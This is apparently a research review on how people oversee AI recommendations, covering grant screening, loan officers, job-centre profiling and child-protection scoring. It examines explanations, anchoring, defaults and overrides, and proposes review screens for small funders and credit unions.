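Screeners were sometimes right to agree with this AI. The researchers had made it strict because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions, and screeners working alone rejected a smaller share. Outside judges later rated the proposals, which gives a better measure of quality. Proposals that screeners passed scored higher for innovation than those they failed, by 0.15 points without AI, 0.37 with the AI's recommendation alone and 0.31 with an explanation added. On the judges' other three measures, the gap was also wider with AI, and the differences between the two AI screens were too small to favour either. Lane and colleagues conclude that both AI screens worked better than human-only screening and that explanations brought no further improvement.

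The published evidence on wrongly rejected proposals is less complete. Lane and colleagues say only that explanations "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions". Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of their paper, which counts a rejection as wrong if an independent expert panel thought the proposal should have advanced. In that version, explanations substantially increased wrong rejections, and only recommendations without explanations improved decisions.

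Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when the AI wrongly rejected a good proposal, screeners overrode it 80% of the time without an explanation and 40% of the time with one. If this is right, explanations tripled the share of those proposals that screeners also rejected, from 20% to 60%. However, across all 28 proposals that the AI rejected, overrides fell only from 40% to 35%. Both sets of figures can be right if the AI was wrong about a handful of the 28, perhaps three to five. Many people judged each proposal, but so few proposals are a weak basis for predicting what would happen in another competition.

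Average decision times were about the same on all three screens, which is probably part of the problem with the explanations. Each explanation was about 200 words, or most of a minute's reading, and a countdown gave screeners two and a half minutes for the whole proposal. They must therefore have skipped some of the explanations or spent less time on the proposals themselves.

### Do explanations improve oversight?

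The usual argument for explanations is that they let a reviewer spot the AI's bad reasons, which works if those reasons point to something the reviewer can check. But a large language model generates its explanation as it does any other text, by producing plausible words, so the explanation isn't a record of how the model reached its answer. It can be fluent and convincing when the recommendation is wrong.

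Other experiments are mostly consistent with the MIT Solve result. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that narrative explanations made people rely on the AI somewhat more but didn't make them more accurate, however persuasive the text was. DHInsights, a trade site, describes a study in which people without clinical training diagnosed medical images. When the AI was right, written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than its bare answer did. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% without one. Such explanations could still help overall if the AI is nearly always right, but they make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes, which is the purpose of review.

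Some studies have found that explanations help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 731 people to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind agreement when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites a study in which counterfactual explanations improved decisions. These state what would have to be different for the output to change, such as "the score would be 4 if the application included two quotes". The same paper also cites a warning that people misread explanations because of superficial features and their own biases.

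These results suggest that an explanation should make claims the reviewer can check. "The budget has no supporting evidence" is a useful explanation for the hall kitchen's score of 2, because the officer can open the attachments and see that it is false. "The project lacks ambition" gives the officer nothing to check, so its main effect is to persuade. MIT Solve's results support the point about persuasion better than the point about checking. Explanations swayed people on subjective criteria, but they didn't lead to more overrides on objective ones, where checking was possible. Screeners with explanations did override objective rejections more often when they clicked around the proposal more, though people who already disagreed may have clicked more to confirm their view. A checkable explanation is of little use if the reviewer doesn't check it, which is a good reason to put the evidence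 next to the explanation.

The general claim that explanations improve oversight is therefore wrong, or at least far too broad. A council that buys a scoring tool because it "explains its decisions" should ask whether an officer could disprove an explanation from the file within a minute or so. (Loan officers, who can phone the applicant, may be able to check more.)

### Deciding before seeing the advice

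A screen can also hide the recommendation until the reviewer has formed an opinion. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little. Goulas and colleagues observed anchoring in the teachers they studied.

The best-known study, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), compared ordinary screens, which showed an AI's suggestion and an explanation, with three screens designed to make people think. One showed the suggestion only on request, one made people wait for it, and one asked for their own answer first and then let them change it. Among 199 participants, these three screens reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

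Later work gives the idea partial support. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which teams did worse if the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. But in *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues found a drawback when they asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so the procedure did not make them better at judging when to trust it. It took no more time, probably because they had to read the X-ray anyway.

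Hiding the score therefore suits doubtful cases best. An officer who overrides the AI will often be right if 20% of the recommendations in a queue are wrong, but will usually be mistaken if only 1% are. In interviews after the MIT Solve experiment, several screeners asked to form an opinion before seeing the AI's, so at least some reviewers would welcome the extra step.

Another approach is to show the case for both answers. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave them hard questions with two possible answers. Everyone could freely question a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half first had to read its arguments for each answer. These arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

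In a second study, people received long answers from GPT-4 and could check them by searching online. Half of them also had research guidance from the same AI, but it made no overall difference. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A fund that tells its volunteers to "check online if unsure" could therefore make them more confident in a wrong answer. They may look for pages that support the answer they have already read, which is the confirmation bias mentioned in the paper's title.

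A chat box for questioning the AI isn't a safe remedy either. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people who could talk to an AI did better than both the AI alone and people working alone. On factual questions, those who went beyond one exchange with the AI were less likely to be right. People probably talked longer about questions they found hard, so the conversations may not have caused the errors. But participants could have done well by answering what they knew and accepting the AI's answer to everything else. With that strategy, a volunteer who knows little about building costs would accept the AI's assessment of a quote even when it was wrong.

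### Confidence, default buttons and written reasons

A confidence display is meant to help reviewers see which cases need a closer look, but it can do so only if the number matches the real error rate. At MIT Solve, GPT-4 produced a probability for each scoring criterion after writing out its reasoning, and *The Narrative AI Advantage* cautions that these scores are not true probabilities. In Benk and Miller's study, the screen with uncertainty cues shifted people's decision criterion the most, but it also included explanations, so the cues themselves may have had no effect or even a helpful one.

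A record of past errors is easier to interpret than "94% confident". If officers reread 200 past applications that scored 2 and found the software wrong on 12 of them, the screen can show those numbers. They take a few seconds to read and give reviewers the error rate they need to set a sensible criterion. The fund can update the figure as it checks more cases.

If "approve" is already selected, the reviewer can approve without thinking and may assume that the organisation expects it. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The question was hypothetical and had no right answer, so these figures can't predict how often reviewers would catch an AI's mistakes.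 The MIT Solve screeners had to select pass or fail themselves, so their decisions don't show what effect a preselected answer would have had. Still, removing a default adds only one click per case and leaves a clearer record that somebody made a choice.

Requiring a reason can make people think, but requiring one only for rejections can also make them less willing to reject, as having to type corrections did for Beck and colleagues' participants. MIT Solve's screeners similarly had to select a failed criterion when they rejected a proposal but not when they passed one. All three versions of the screen had this requirement, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

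The review form should ask for a one-line reason whichever way the reviewer decides. If each line takes 30 seconds, a volunteer committee with 72 reviews a month would spend 36 minutes a month writing them. A reason such as "quotes attached, total matches budget" also shows the chair that someone opened the file. The form should ask which document or fact decided the matter, because an answer like "looks fine" doesn't show that anyone checked.

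### What happens over three months

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, but a grants officer may use the same screen for years. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to comment on at least five of its conversations a week. The tutors worked on the loop, reviewing conversations afterwards rather than approving replies before students saw them.

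After six weeks, the tutors described the task as repetitive, and they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. They also weren't sure how the AI ought to behave, and one said that commenting felt "like giving an opinion". In week nine, the researchers introduced a new version of the screen with several features:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review,
- a way to save a conversation for later,
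- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' own comments,
- a page for sharing cases with other tutors, and
- a way to send a message to the student.

They also changed the AI's instructions once, to reflect the tutors' earlier comments.

The tutors valued the filter because it let them pick more interesting conversations. The sharing page gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes, and the other rated it the same. But seven rated their connection to other people the same or lower, and they remained unsure whether their comments mattered. The researchers conclude that a screen can't make up for a process in which comments don't visibly lead to changes.

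With eight people, no comparison group and several changes at once, the study can't show which feature helped. It also measured how the tutors felt about the work, not how many errors they caught. Some features might even make reviewers miss errors. For example, a filter for interesting cases would lead them away from dull ones, which usually include duplicate invoices. A grants fund could let officers choose the order of their cases without letting them skip any. The finding about impact is easier to apply, since the fund could tell officers each month which of their overrides led to a correction in the software.

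### A screen for the hall kitchen

The residents' association has applied for £4,000, and the AI has given the application a score of 2. Because a 2 would mean refusal and few refused applicants appeal, the fund sends the application to an officer. The screen below combines the best-supported designs. Nobody has tested the combination, and the times are estimates.

| What the officer sees | Evidence for it | Extra time |
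|---|---|---|
| The application, the attachments and the criteria, with the AI's score hidden until the officer enters a provisional one | Buçinca and colleagues' screens reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, and Goulas and colleagues' teachers stayed too close to the mark they saw | 15 seconds |
| The AI's score, with a line stating that 12 of 200 past scores of 2 were wrong | Reviewers need the error rate to set their criterion, and MIT Solve's AI gave scores that were not true probabilities | 5 seconds |
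| For objective criteria, a short reason beside the documents it concerns, and a list of files the software failed to open | Explanations helped in the maze study when they made checking easy, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused more unsafe requests when they saw the details | 60 seconds |
| For subjective criteria, a score without any written argument | Explanations at MIT Solve increased agreement with subjective rejections but didn't improve the choice of proposals | None |
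| "Shortlist" and "refuse" buttons of equal size, with neither selected | Johnson and Goldstein's defaults changed people's answers | 1 click |
| One line naming the fact that decided the matter, whichever button the officer presses | Beck and colleagues' participants flagged fewer errors when only flagging took extra work | 30 seconds |
| A monthly note on what happened after earlier overrides | Faas and colleagues' tutors didn't know whether their comments mattered | 2 minutes a month |

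The officer reads the application, opens both builders' quotes and enters a provisional score of 4. The screen then shows the AI's score of 2, its reason, "no evidence for the budget", and a note that the software couldn't open two attachments. The officer can see at once that the AI's objection is false, presses "shortlist" and writes "two quotes attached, total matches". If the AI's score and a paragraph about weak financial planning had appeared first, the officer might have read the quotes less carefully or not at all.

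The additions lengthen a 20-minute reading by just under two minutes. Over 72 readings, that takes a little more than two of the committee's 24 hours, enough to read about six more applications. A committee that can't spare the time should keep the hidden score and the unselected buttons, which together take about 20 minutes a month.

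## What loan officers add to AI recommendations

The grants officer in the hall kitchen example could check only what the association had sent. A loan officer can also phone an applicant and ask why sales fell in March or what a court case was about. The call is worth making only if the answers lead to better decisions than the AI's recommendation would. Software alone did better in a very large experiment on car loans, but the results of several studies of small-business and personal loans were more favourable to loan officers.

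### The case for removing the officer

One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States launched automated underwriting in 2013, using an algorithm to decide whether to lend and on what terms. The lender ran the system alongside its human underwriters, and each application had an even chance of going to either. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the human underwriters' loans.

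In conference slides, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reported that about two million applications led to some 140,000 loans. The human underwriters' loans had a profit rate of 26.4%, and the algorithm's rate was 2.7 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 10%. The human underwriters' default rate works out to about 23.5%, so many of these borrowers were risky. The algorithm's default rate was 1.6 points lower, a relative decrease of about 7%. The algorithm also charged interest rates 0.44 points higher, which probably explains part of the extra profit.

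Some of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender competed in auctions for loans from dealerships, and it imposed restrictions and a higher interest rate on risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. To win business, an underwriter could still offer these borrowers a competitive rate on a loan just below 125%. The borrowers human underwriters approved just below this limit had more debt and more past bankruptcies, yet they got a further discount. After three years, the algorithm's loans in this range had a default rate 8 points lower than the human underwriters' loans, and its lead in profit was 7.5 points instead of 2.7.

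The rest of the gap came largely from complicated cases. The algorithm led by about 4.2 points for borrowers with both a low credit score and heavy debts, compared with 1.8 for other borrowers. On simple, low-risk loans, people and the algorithm did about equally well. This contradicts the common advice to automate the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people, at least when a case is hard because there are many numbers to weigh.

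The human underwriters had no AI recommendation to work from, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with one. They also bought loans through dealerships, and probably had little chance to learn anything about borrowers beyond what was in the file. The experiment measured results by the lender's profit, but in a credit union the members who pay the higher interest also own the lender.

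### A lender that brought its officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small-business owners. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and software alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. Competition also pushed it towards a broader range of small businesses, for which soft information probably matters more. The company responded by hiring experienced loan officers from other lenders.

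A customer officer now helps each applicant fill in the form and collects the business's accounts. The AI adds more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry. It recommends approval or refusal and suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even for applicants it would refuse. The company assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer then makes the final decision and must record the reasons and any new information.

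The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers offered much more generous terms than the AI recommended. Their average credit limit was 161,846 yuan (roughly £17,500), compared with the AI's 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of the AI's 18.2% and lent for 25 months instead of 17. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved.

### Estimating what the AI would have earned

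Nobody knows what the company would have earned by following the AI, because the officers had the final say. Chen and colleagues estimated it for each loan in three steps:

1. They scaled the amount borrowed by the ratio of the AI's recommended credit limit to the officer's.
2. They scaled the repayments by the same ratio, assuming that the borrower would have defaulted under the AI's terms if, and only if, they defaulted in reality.
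3. They recalculated the interest at the AI's recommended rate. If the AI had recommended refusal, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average rate.

In the paper's worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made a profit of 5,933 yuan. The calculation assumes that the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 yuan under the AI's recommendation, because its limit was half the officer's. The profit would then have been 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference, 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

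Across all the loans, the average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan with the officers' decisions and an estimated 12,109 yuan with the AI's. The difference was 1,044 yuan (about £110) per loan, before deducting the officers' wages. The officers' contribution averaged 0.21% of the amount borrowed. The effect varied widely, and officers lowered the estimated profit on about 43% of loans.

In the worked example, the officer came out ahead only because the first step of the calculation halved the AI's loan. The AI's terms earned more per yuan lent, 7.0% against the officer's 5.9%, and its limit would have allowed the 100,000 yuan that the borrower drew. If the borrower had drawn that sum under the AI's terms, the profit would have been about 6,980 yuan, and the officer would have cost the company about 1,050 yuan. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that people with higher limits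 borrow more. When they instead assumed that the borrower would draw the same sum under either limit, their findings on what makes officers useful were in the same direction but much weaker.

The second step is harder to defend. Liu (2026), in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls it the most troubling assumption because it implies that the AI's recommendations contain no extra information about who will default. Suppose an officer doubles a loan and the larger debt ruins the borrower. This is the most harmful kind of override, but the calculation assumes the borrower would also have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan. If the AI recommended refusing a loan and the officer approved it anyway, a default on that loan also counts against the AI.

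About 16% of the loans defaulted, which the company defines as a payment more than ten days late. Chen and colleagues got similar results without these loans, but excluding them removes the cases in which the AI's warnings would have been most valuable. The company also recovers nearly all the principal it lends, partly by contacting borrowers' relatives and business associates to shame the borrowers into paying. A lender that won't do this would lose more from each bad override. The positive average is therefore weak evidence that officers make better decisions than the AI. The study is more useful for comparing officers' good decisions with their bad ones.

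### What made officers more or less useful

Chen and colleagues identified particular kinds of soft information in the officers' written comments. One officer noted that a borrower's son strongly supported the family business and might help with repayment. Another recorded that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation, which was now finished. The researchers also looked for signs of conflicting interests, distrust of the algorithm and fatigue.

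On 1 July 2024, in the middle of the study period, the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on the number of loans approved and half on the default rate of loans approved in the previous 12 months. Loan quality had not explicitly counted before. The table shows the difference each factor made to the officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

| Factor | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
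|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer noted family support | 12.7% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer noted business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
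| Officer was behind on approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote region | 12.6% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had processed | 17.6% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval came just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |
| Approval came at a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

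The gains from soft information are smaller than most of the losses. Noting family support added 0.46 points, while sharing a home province with the borrower subtracted a full point. A Chinese province can have tens of millions of people, so most of these officers had probably never met the borrower, and a friendship could well have a larger effect.

Targets also affected decisions. A large screen in the meeting room showed every officer's approvals in real time. Officers who were behind their colleagues' usual pace for that time of day made worse decisions, especially after July, when half of the evaluation still depended on volume. Remote regions mattered because loan officers were supposed to make long journeys there to check that customer officers weren't misrepresenting applicants.

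The two measures of distrust are less convincing. Chen and colleagues treat poor decisions about borrowers with several loans as a sign that officers were ignoring an AI that handles complicated cases better. Officers may instead have found these cases difficult, as the car lender's underwriters did. The other measure, asking for a document the AI has already read, could be ordinary diligence, and its effect was no longer reliable once the analysis included all the factors together. Some officers did distrust the software, including one who told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model".

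Peak hours, 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m., are also a rough measure of fatigue. They have the most approvals, so haste could explain the result as well as tiredness.

The new evaluation seems to have led officers to use soft information better and favour fewer people from their home province. It was also associated with worse results at peak hours and on complicated loans, perhaps because officers who feared defaults relied more on their own judgement and became exhausted. However, there was no comparison group, and the company separated its lending and sales departments at around the same time, which could also have reduced the pressure to approve weak applicants. All twelve factors together left most of the variation in the officers' contribution unexplained.

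### The missing applications

Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping information about applicants it rejects, so the study includes only loans that an officer approved. Chen and colleagues argue that leaving out rejected applicants does little harm, because officers rarely rejected anyone the AI had approved, and when both rejected an applicant, the officer added nothing.

But without data on refused applications, nobody can calculate how often officers overrode the AI. Suppose officers approved 1,000 loans, 610 of them against the AI's advice. If the AI had recommended 1,000 refusals in total, the officers overturned 61% of them, which would suggest they largely ignored its advice. If it had recommended 5,000, they overturned about 12%, which would suggest they made exceptions selectively.

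The missing refusals also make the soft information look one-sided. Family support, a referral and good prospects are reasons to lend. An officer who learned in the interview that the business's main customer was about to leave would have refused the loan, and the case would be missing from the data. The study therefore can't measure how much officers save by refusing loans, or how many good borrowers they wrongly turn away.

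Liu adds that officers may have approved AI-rejected applicants only when the soft information was unusually strong, which would exaggerate its value. The bias is probably reversed for personal ties and targets, whose true effects could be even worse than the table suggests. Liu proposes publishing a count of the applicants whom the AI approved and the officers refused. If they made up under 5% of applications, the gap would matter little, but at 20% or 30% the comparisons would need much stronger caveats.

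### Overriding the algorithm at the right time

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on disagreement between human evaluators and an algorithm working together on loan applications. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and they either saw the algorithm's reasons or didn't. Joint decisions were better than those the evaluators or the algorithm made alone, by an amount that varied across the four conditions.

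In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that seeing the reasons for the algorithm's recommendations didn't make evaluators override it much more often, but it made their overrides more selective. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. A manager who tracked only the override rate would have missed this improvement. Lu gave no figures for these changes, so readers can't judge from the interview whether the gain would cover an officer's wages.

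The most useful prompt for an override was algorithm self-contradiction, the researchers' term for conflicting signals from the algorithm. For example, it might recommend refusing a shopkeeper a loan while listing her steady income and clean repayment record among its main factors. Evaluators who noticed such conflicts tended to disagree with the algorithm when disagreement was warranted. According to *The Power of Disagreement*, differences in how people and the algorithm reached decisions also led to disagreement, but not to better results. Lu said that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

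*1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related two-stage experiment that Lu and Zhang ran with a large Asian microloan company. When evaluators had both a large volume of information about applicants and the algorithm's explanations, they achieved a lower default rate than the algorithm alone. With only one of the two, they did not improve on the algorithm's results. The explanations apparently led them to reexamine the applicants' information. They connected new details with facts that had been overlooked, which sometimes corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

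These results are more encouraging than MIT Solve's, perhaps because a loan officer can check an algorithm's stated factors against an applicant's records. The two loan experiments share two authors, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

### A banker's influence on customers

Officers can also affect what customers do with AI advice. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. An AI trained on about a million past loans estimated each borrower's risk of default, and it was right 73% of the time on loans not used in its training.

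In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, before and after seeing the AI's risk rating, and made the final decision on whether to recommend investing. They were paid for accuracy. Their recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time and were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's. That gap could easily be chance, since a rough calculation gives a plausible range from 8 points less accurate to 2 points more accurate.

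Although the average difference was small, the bankers must have disagreed with the AI on about 30 of every 100 recommendations. There were only two possible recommendations, so whenever they disagreed, one of them was right. The bankers must have improved on the AI about 13 or 14 times and done worse 16 or 17 times. They saw the same seven facts as the AI, including the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing, and couldn't question anyone, so their chance of being right when they disagreed with it was close to 50%.

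In the second stage, 130 customers visiting two branches decided whether to invest in ten loans, using money the researchers provided. They decided first without advice and then with it. Some received advice from the AI alone, and others from a banker working with AI. On the four loans where the advice was the same from both sources, customers followed it 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3% when it came from the AI alone.

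A third group received the joint advice but believed it came from a banker without AI, and followed it about as often as those who knew about the AI. So customers don't seem to have reasoned that a banker and an AI together would be more accurate than either alone. A further online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust when a human was involved, especially with risky investments.

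Yang and colleagues found that customers who received a banker's advice ended up better off, because the advice was usually right. But customers who trust a banker's name will probably follow wrong advice more readily too. A bank could add a banker who doesn't improve its recommendations, see more customers follow them, and wrongly conclude that human review works. It should therefore measure the accuracy of its advice separately from how many customers follow it.

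### What the officer knows that the model doesn't

Most of these results can be explained by what information the officer had that the software lacked. The German bankers had no such information and didn't improve the advice. The car underwriters probably had very little, and they also had a reason to bid too low for risky loans. The Chinese officers had a half-hour conversation and did better when they recorded what they had learned. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, evaluators who had both a fuller file and the algorithm's reasons prevented some defaults.

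Chen and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Costello and colleagues, on firms that sell goods on credit, that supports this account. Credit risk was lower when lenders had more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation, especially for private clients without social media accounts. An automated system is likely to have the least information about these clients.

*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), a study of the US lending platform LendingClub, is the main exception. The platform randomly selected some borrowers for human verification after its algorithm had set an interest rate. Reviewed borrowers got higher rates than others with identical credit profiles, and the increases predicted defaults better than the algorithm's rates alone did. Woo and colleagues conclude that reviewers interpreted the same information differently and noticed risks the algorithm had missed.

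If Woo and colleagues are right, officers can be useful even without new facts. But verification may have given reviewers information the algorithm lacked, such as a payslip that didn't match the stated income. They also accept that some of the increases may have reflected excessive caution. In that case, some borrowers paid more only because the platform happened to pick them for review.

An officer may also know that circumstances have changed since the software was trained on past loans. Khoei (2026) proposes this as a reason lenders keep human underwriters, and examines it using car loans during the COVID-19 shock. If a credit union officer hears that a local factory will close, the effects may not appear in anyone's credit record for months. The officer should tell whoever maintains the model, because the closure affects many applications.

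### Spending an officer's time at a credit union

A community lender with an AI model should have its officers gather information the model lacks, rather than repeat its calculations. Suppose the model recommends refusing a member who wants £3,000 for a van, because of a court judgment and two months of low income. An officer who reviews the same credit report will probably add little, but one who phones the member may learn that the judgment concerned a disputed repair bill, which the member has since paid, and that the low income followed an operation. The officer can check the first claim with a court record and the second with a letter from the member's employer.

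Even a short interview may cost more than it brings in. At £30 an hour, a half-hour interview costs £15. If the Chinese officers' average contribution of 0.21% of the amount borrowed applied to the credit union, an interview would pay for itself only on loans above about £7,200. On a £2,000 loan, it would bring in about £4. This estimate is too uncertain to base a policy on, but it suggests that interviewing every small borrower would lose money.

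Refusals are different, because the member bears much of the loss. If a wrongly refused member has to pay another lender £300 more, a £15 call is worthwhile when more than one call in 20 prevents a wrong refusal. This assumes that the officer doesn't also approve many loans that members can't repay, which would harm both the members and the credit union. A sensible arrangement would be to phone applicants whom the model recommends refusing and those who ask for large loans, and to let software approve small, safe loans, subject to the rules on automated decisions.

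The credit union should not rank officers publicly or reward them for the number of loans they approve. It can look at repayment instead, but defaults take months to appear, and an officer judged only on defaults can avoid them by refusing every doubtful applicant. The evaluation therefore needs to cover wrongful refusals too. These are hard to observe, although a second officer could review some refused files without seeing the first decision.

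Limits also need watching. If every loan above £10,000 goes to a committee, a cluster of this lender's loans at £9,900 may be equivalent to the car underwriters' 125%.

### Can local knowledge bring favouritism back?

Local knowledge and personal ties often come from the same relationship. An officer who knows that an applicant's sister will help with repayments may know it because all three went to school together. In the Chinese study, referrals from clients or acquaintances were associated with better decisions, while a shared home province was associated with worse ones. This suggests that someone who knows the applicant could supply specific facts in writing, and an officer with no connection to the applicant could make the decision. In villages where everyone knows each other, neighbouring credit unions could decide such cases for one another.

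Even honest soft information can disadvantage some applicants. A newcomer has no member to vouch for them, and someone estranged from their family can't point to a brother with savings. An officer who counts these things in an applicant's favour in effect demands more from those who lack them. The credit union can reduce the problem by accepting other evidence, such as a landlord's record of rent payments, and by asking every applicant in the same position the same questions.

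Officers can also discriminate directly. In *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied loan approvals on a microlending platform and found that evaluators favoured women, partly from a preference unrelated to risk and partly because of their beliefs about how creditworthy each sex was. A rule against prejudice addresses the preference but may miss a mistaken belief, because an evaluator who holds one may think they are only assessing risk.

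Removing loan officers would not eliminate unequal treatment. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a major US fintech platform whose algorithms didn't use race or gender. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to others, which suggests these groups got relatively favourable prices. The researchers traced the disparities to miscalibrated algorithms. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, human evaluators with full information and explanations narrowed the gender gaps, so adding people can improve fairness as well as reduce it.

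A credit union can look for bias in its own overrides. Suppose the model refuses 100 long-standing residents and 100 recent arrivals, and officers reverse the refusal for 30 of the residents but only 10 of the newcomers. Differences between the groups may justify the gap. But if the ten newcomers go on to repay more reliably than the thirty residents, officers may have demanded stronger evidence from newcomers. Forty loans are far too few to show whether they did, and average repayment can differ between groups even when officers apply the same standard to both. Several credit unions could pool their records and compare the borderline cases, if they keep the files of the people they refuse.

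## How local officials and volunteers treat algorithmic advice

Job centre clerks, child protection workers and volunteers who check Wikipedia edits decide on behalf of a community, while loan officers decide for a lender that wants to be repaid. People who decide for a community might resist an algorithm more than a bank's staff would, because they answer to the public, or follow it more closely, because following a rule from head office is safer. There are real examples of both. Job centre clerks in Poland almost never changed an algorithm's result, while child protection workers in Pennsylvania departed from about a third of their tool's strongest recommendations.

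### Poland's job centres

In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* says the software used 24 pieces of data, some from registration and some from an interview. The first profile was for people likely to find work quickly, and the second received most of the resources. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. HIIG, a German internet research institute, puts 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

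The profile was meant as advice that clerks could accept or refuse. According to AlgorithmWatch, early statistics indicated that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Of every 1,000 unemployed people, about 330 would have been in the third profile, and about 320 would have remained there even if every override had moved someone out.

Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each decision in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if anyone later questioned a change. Too much trust in the software was probably not the main reason they followed its advice. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. The clerks needed more time and managers who would support a reasonable override. Training on automation bias would have done little for them.

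The override rate may understate the clerks' influence, because they also entered the interview answers. For example, they had to match a person's main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options. A sympathetic clerk could have chosen the option that led to a better profile and accepted the result without it counting as an override. In many offices, clerks effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated its result as only part of a broader assessment.

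Unemployed people in Poland had no right to challenge the result or ask for human intervention. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out that the scoring rules were in the software but not in any legal act. Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then abolished the system, which job centres used until 2019, according to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights.

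### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child protection hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the people involved. The tool predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home and whether somebody will report the child again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen marks an investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

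For part of the tool's first 17 months, a technical fault made some of its database queries return zeros instead of the correct values. Many scores were right or nearly right, but others were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

Workers often investigated when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported these choices. The county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

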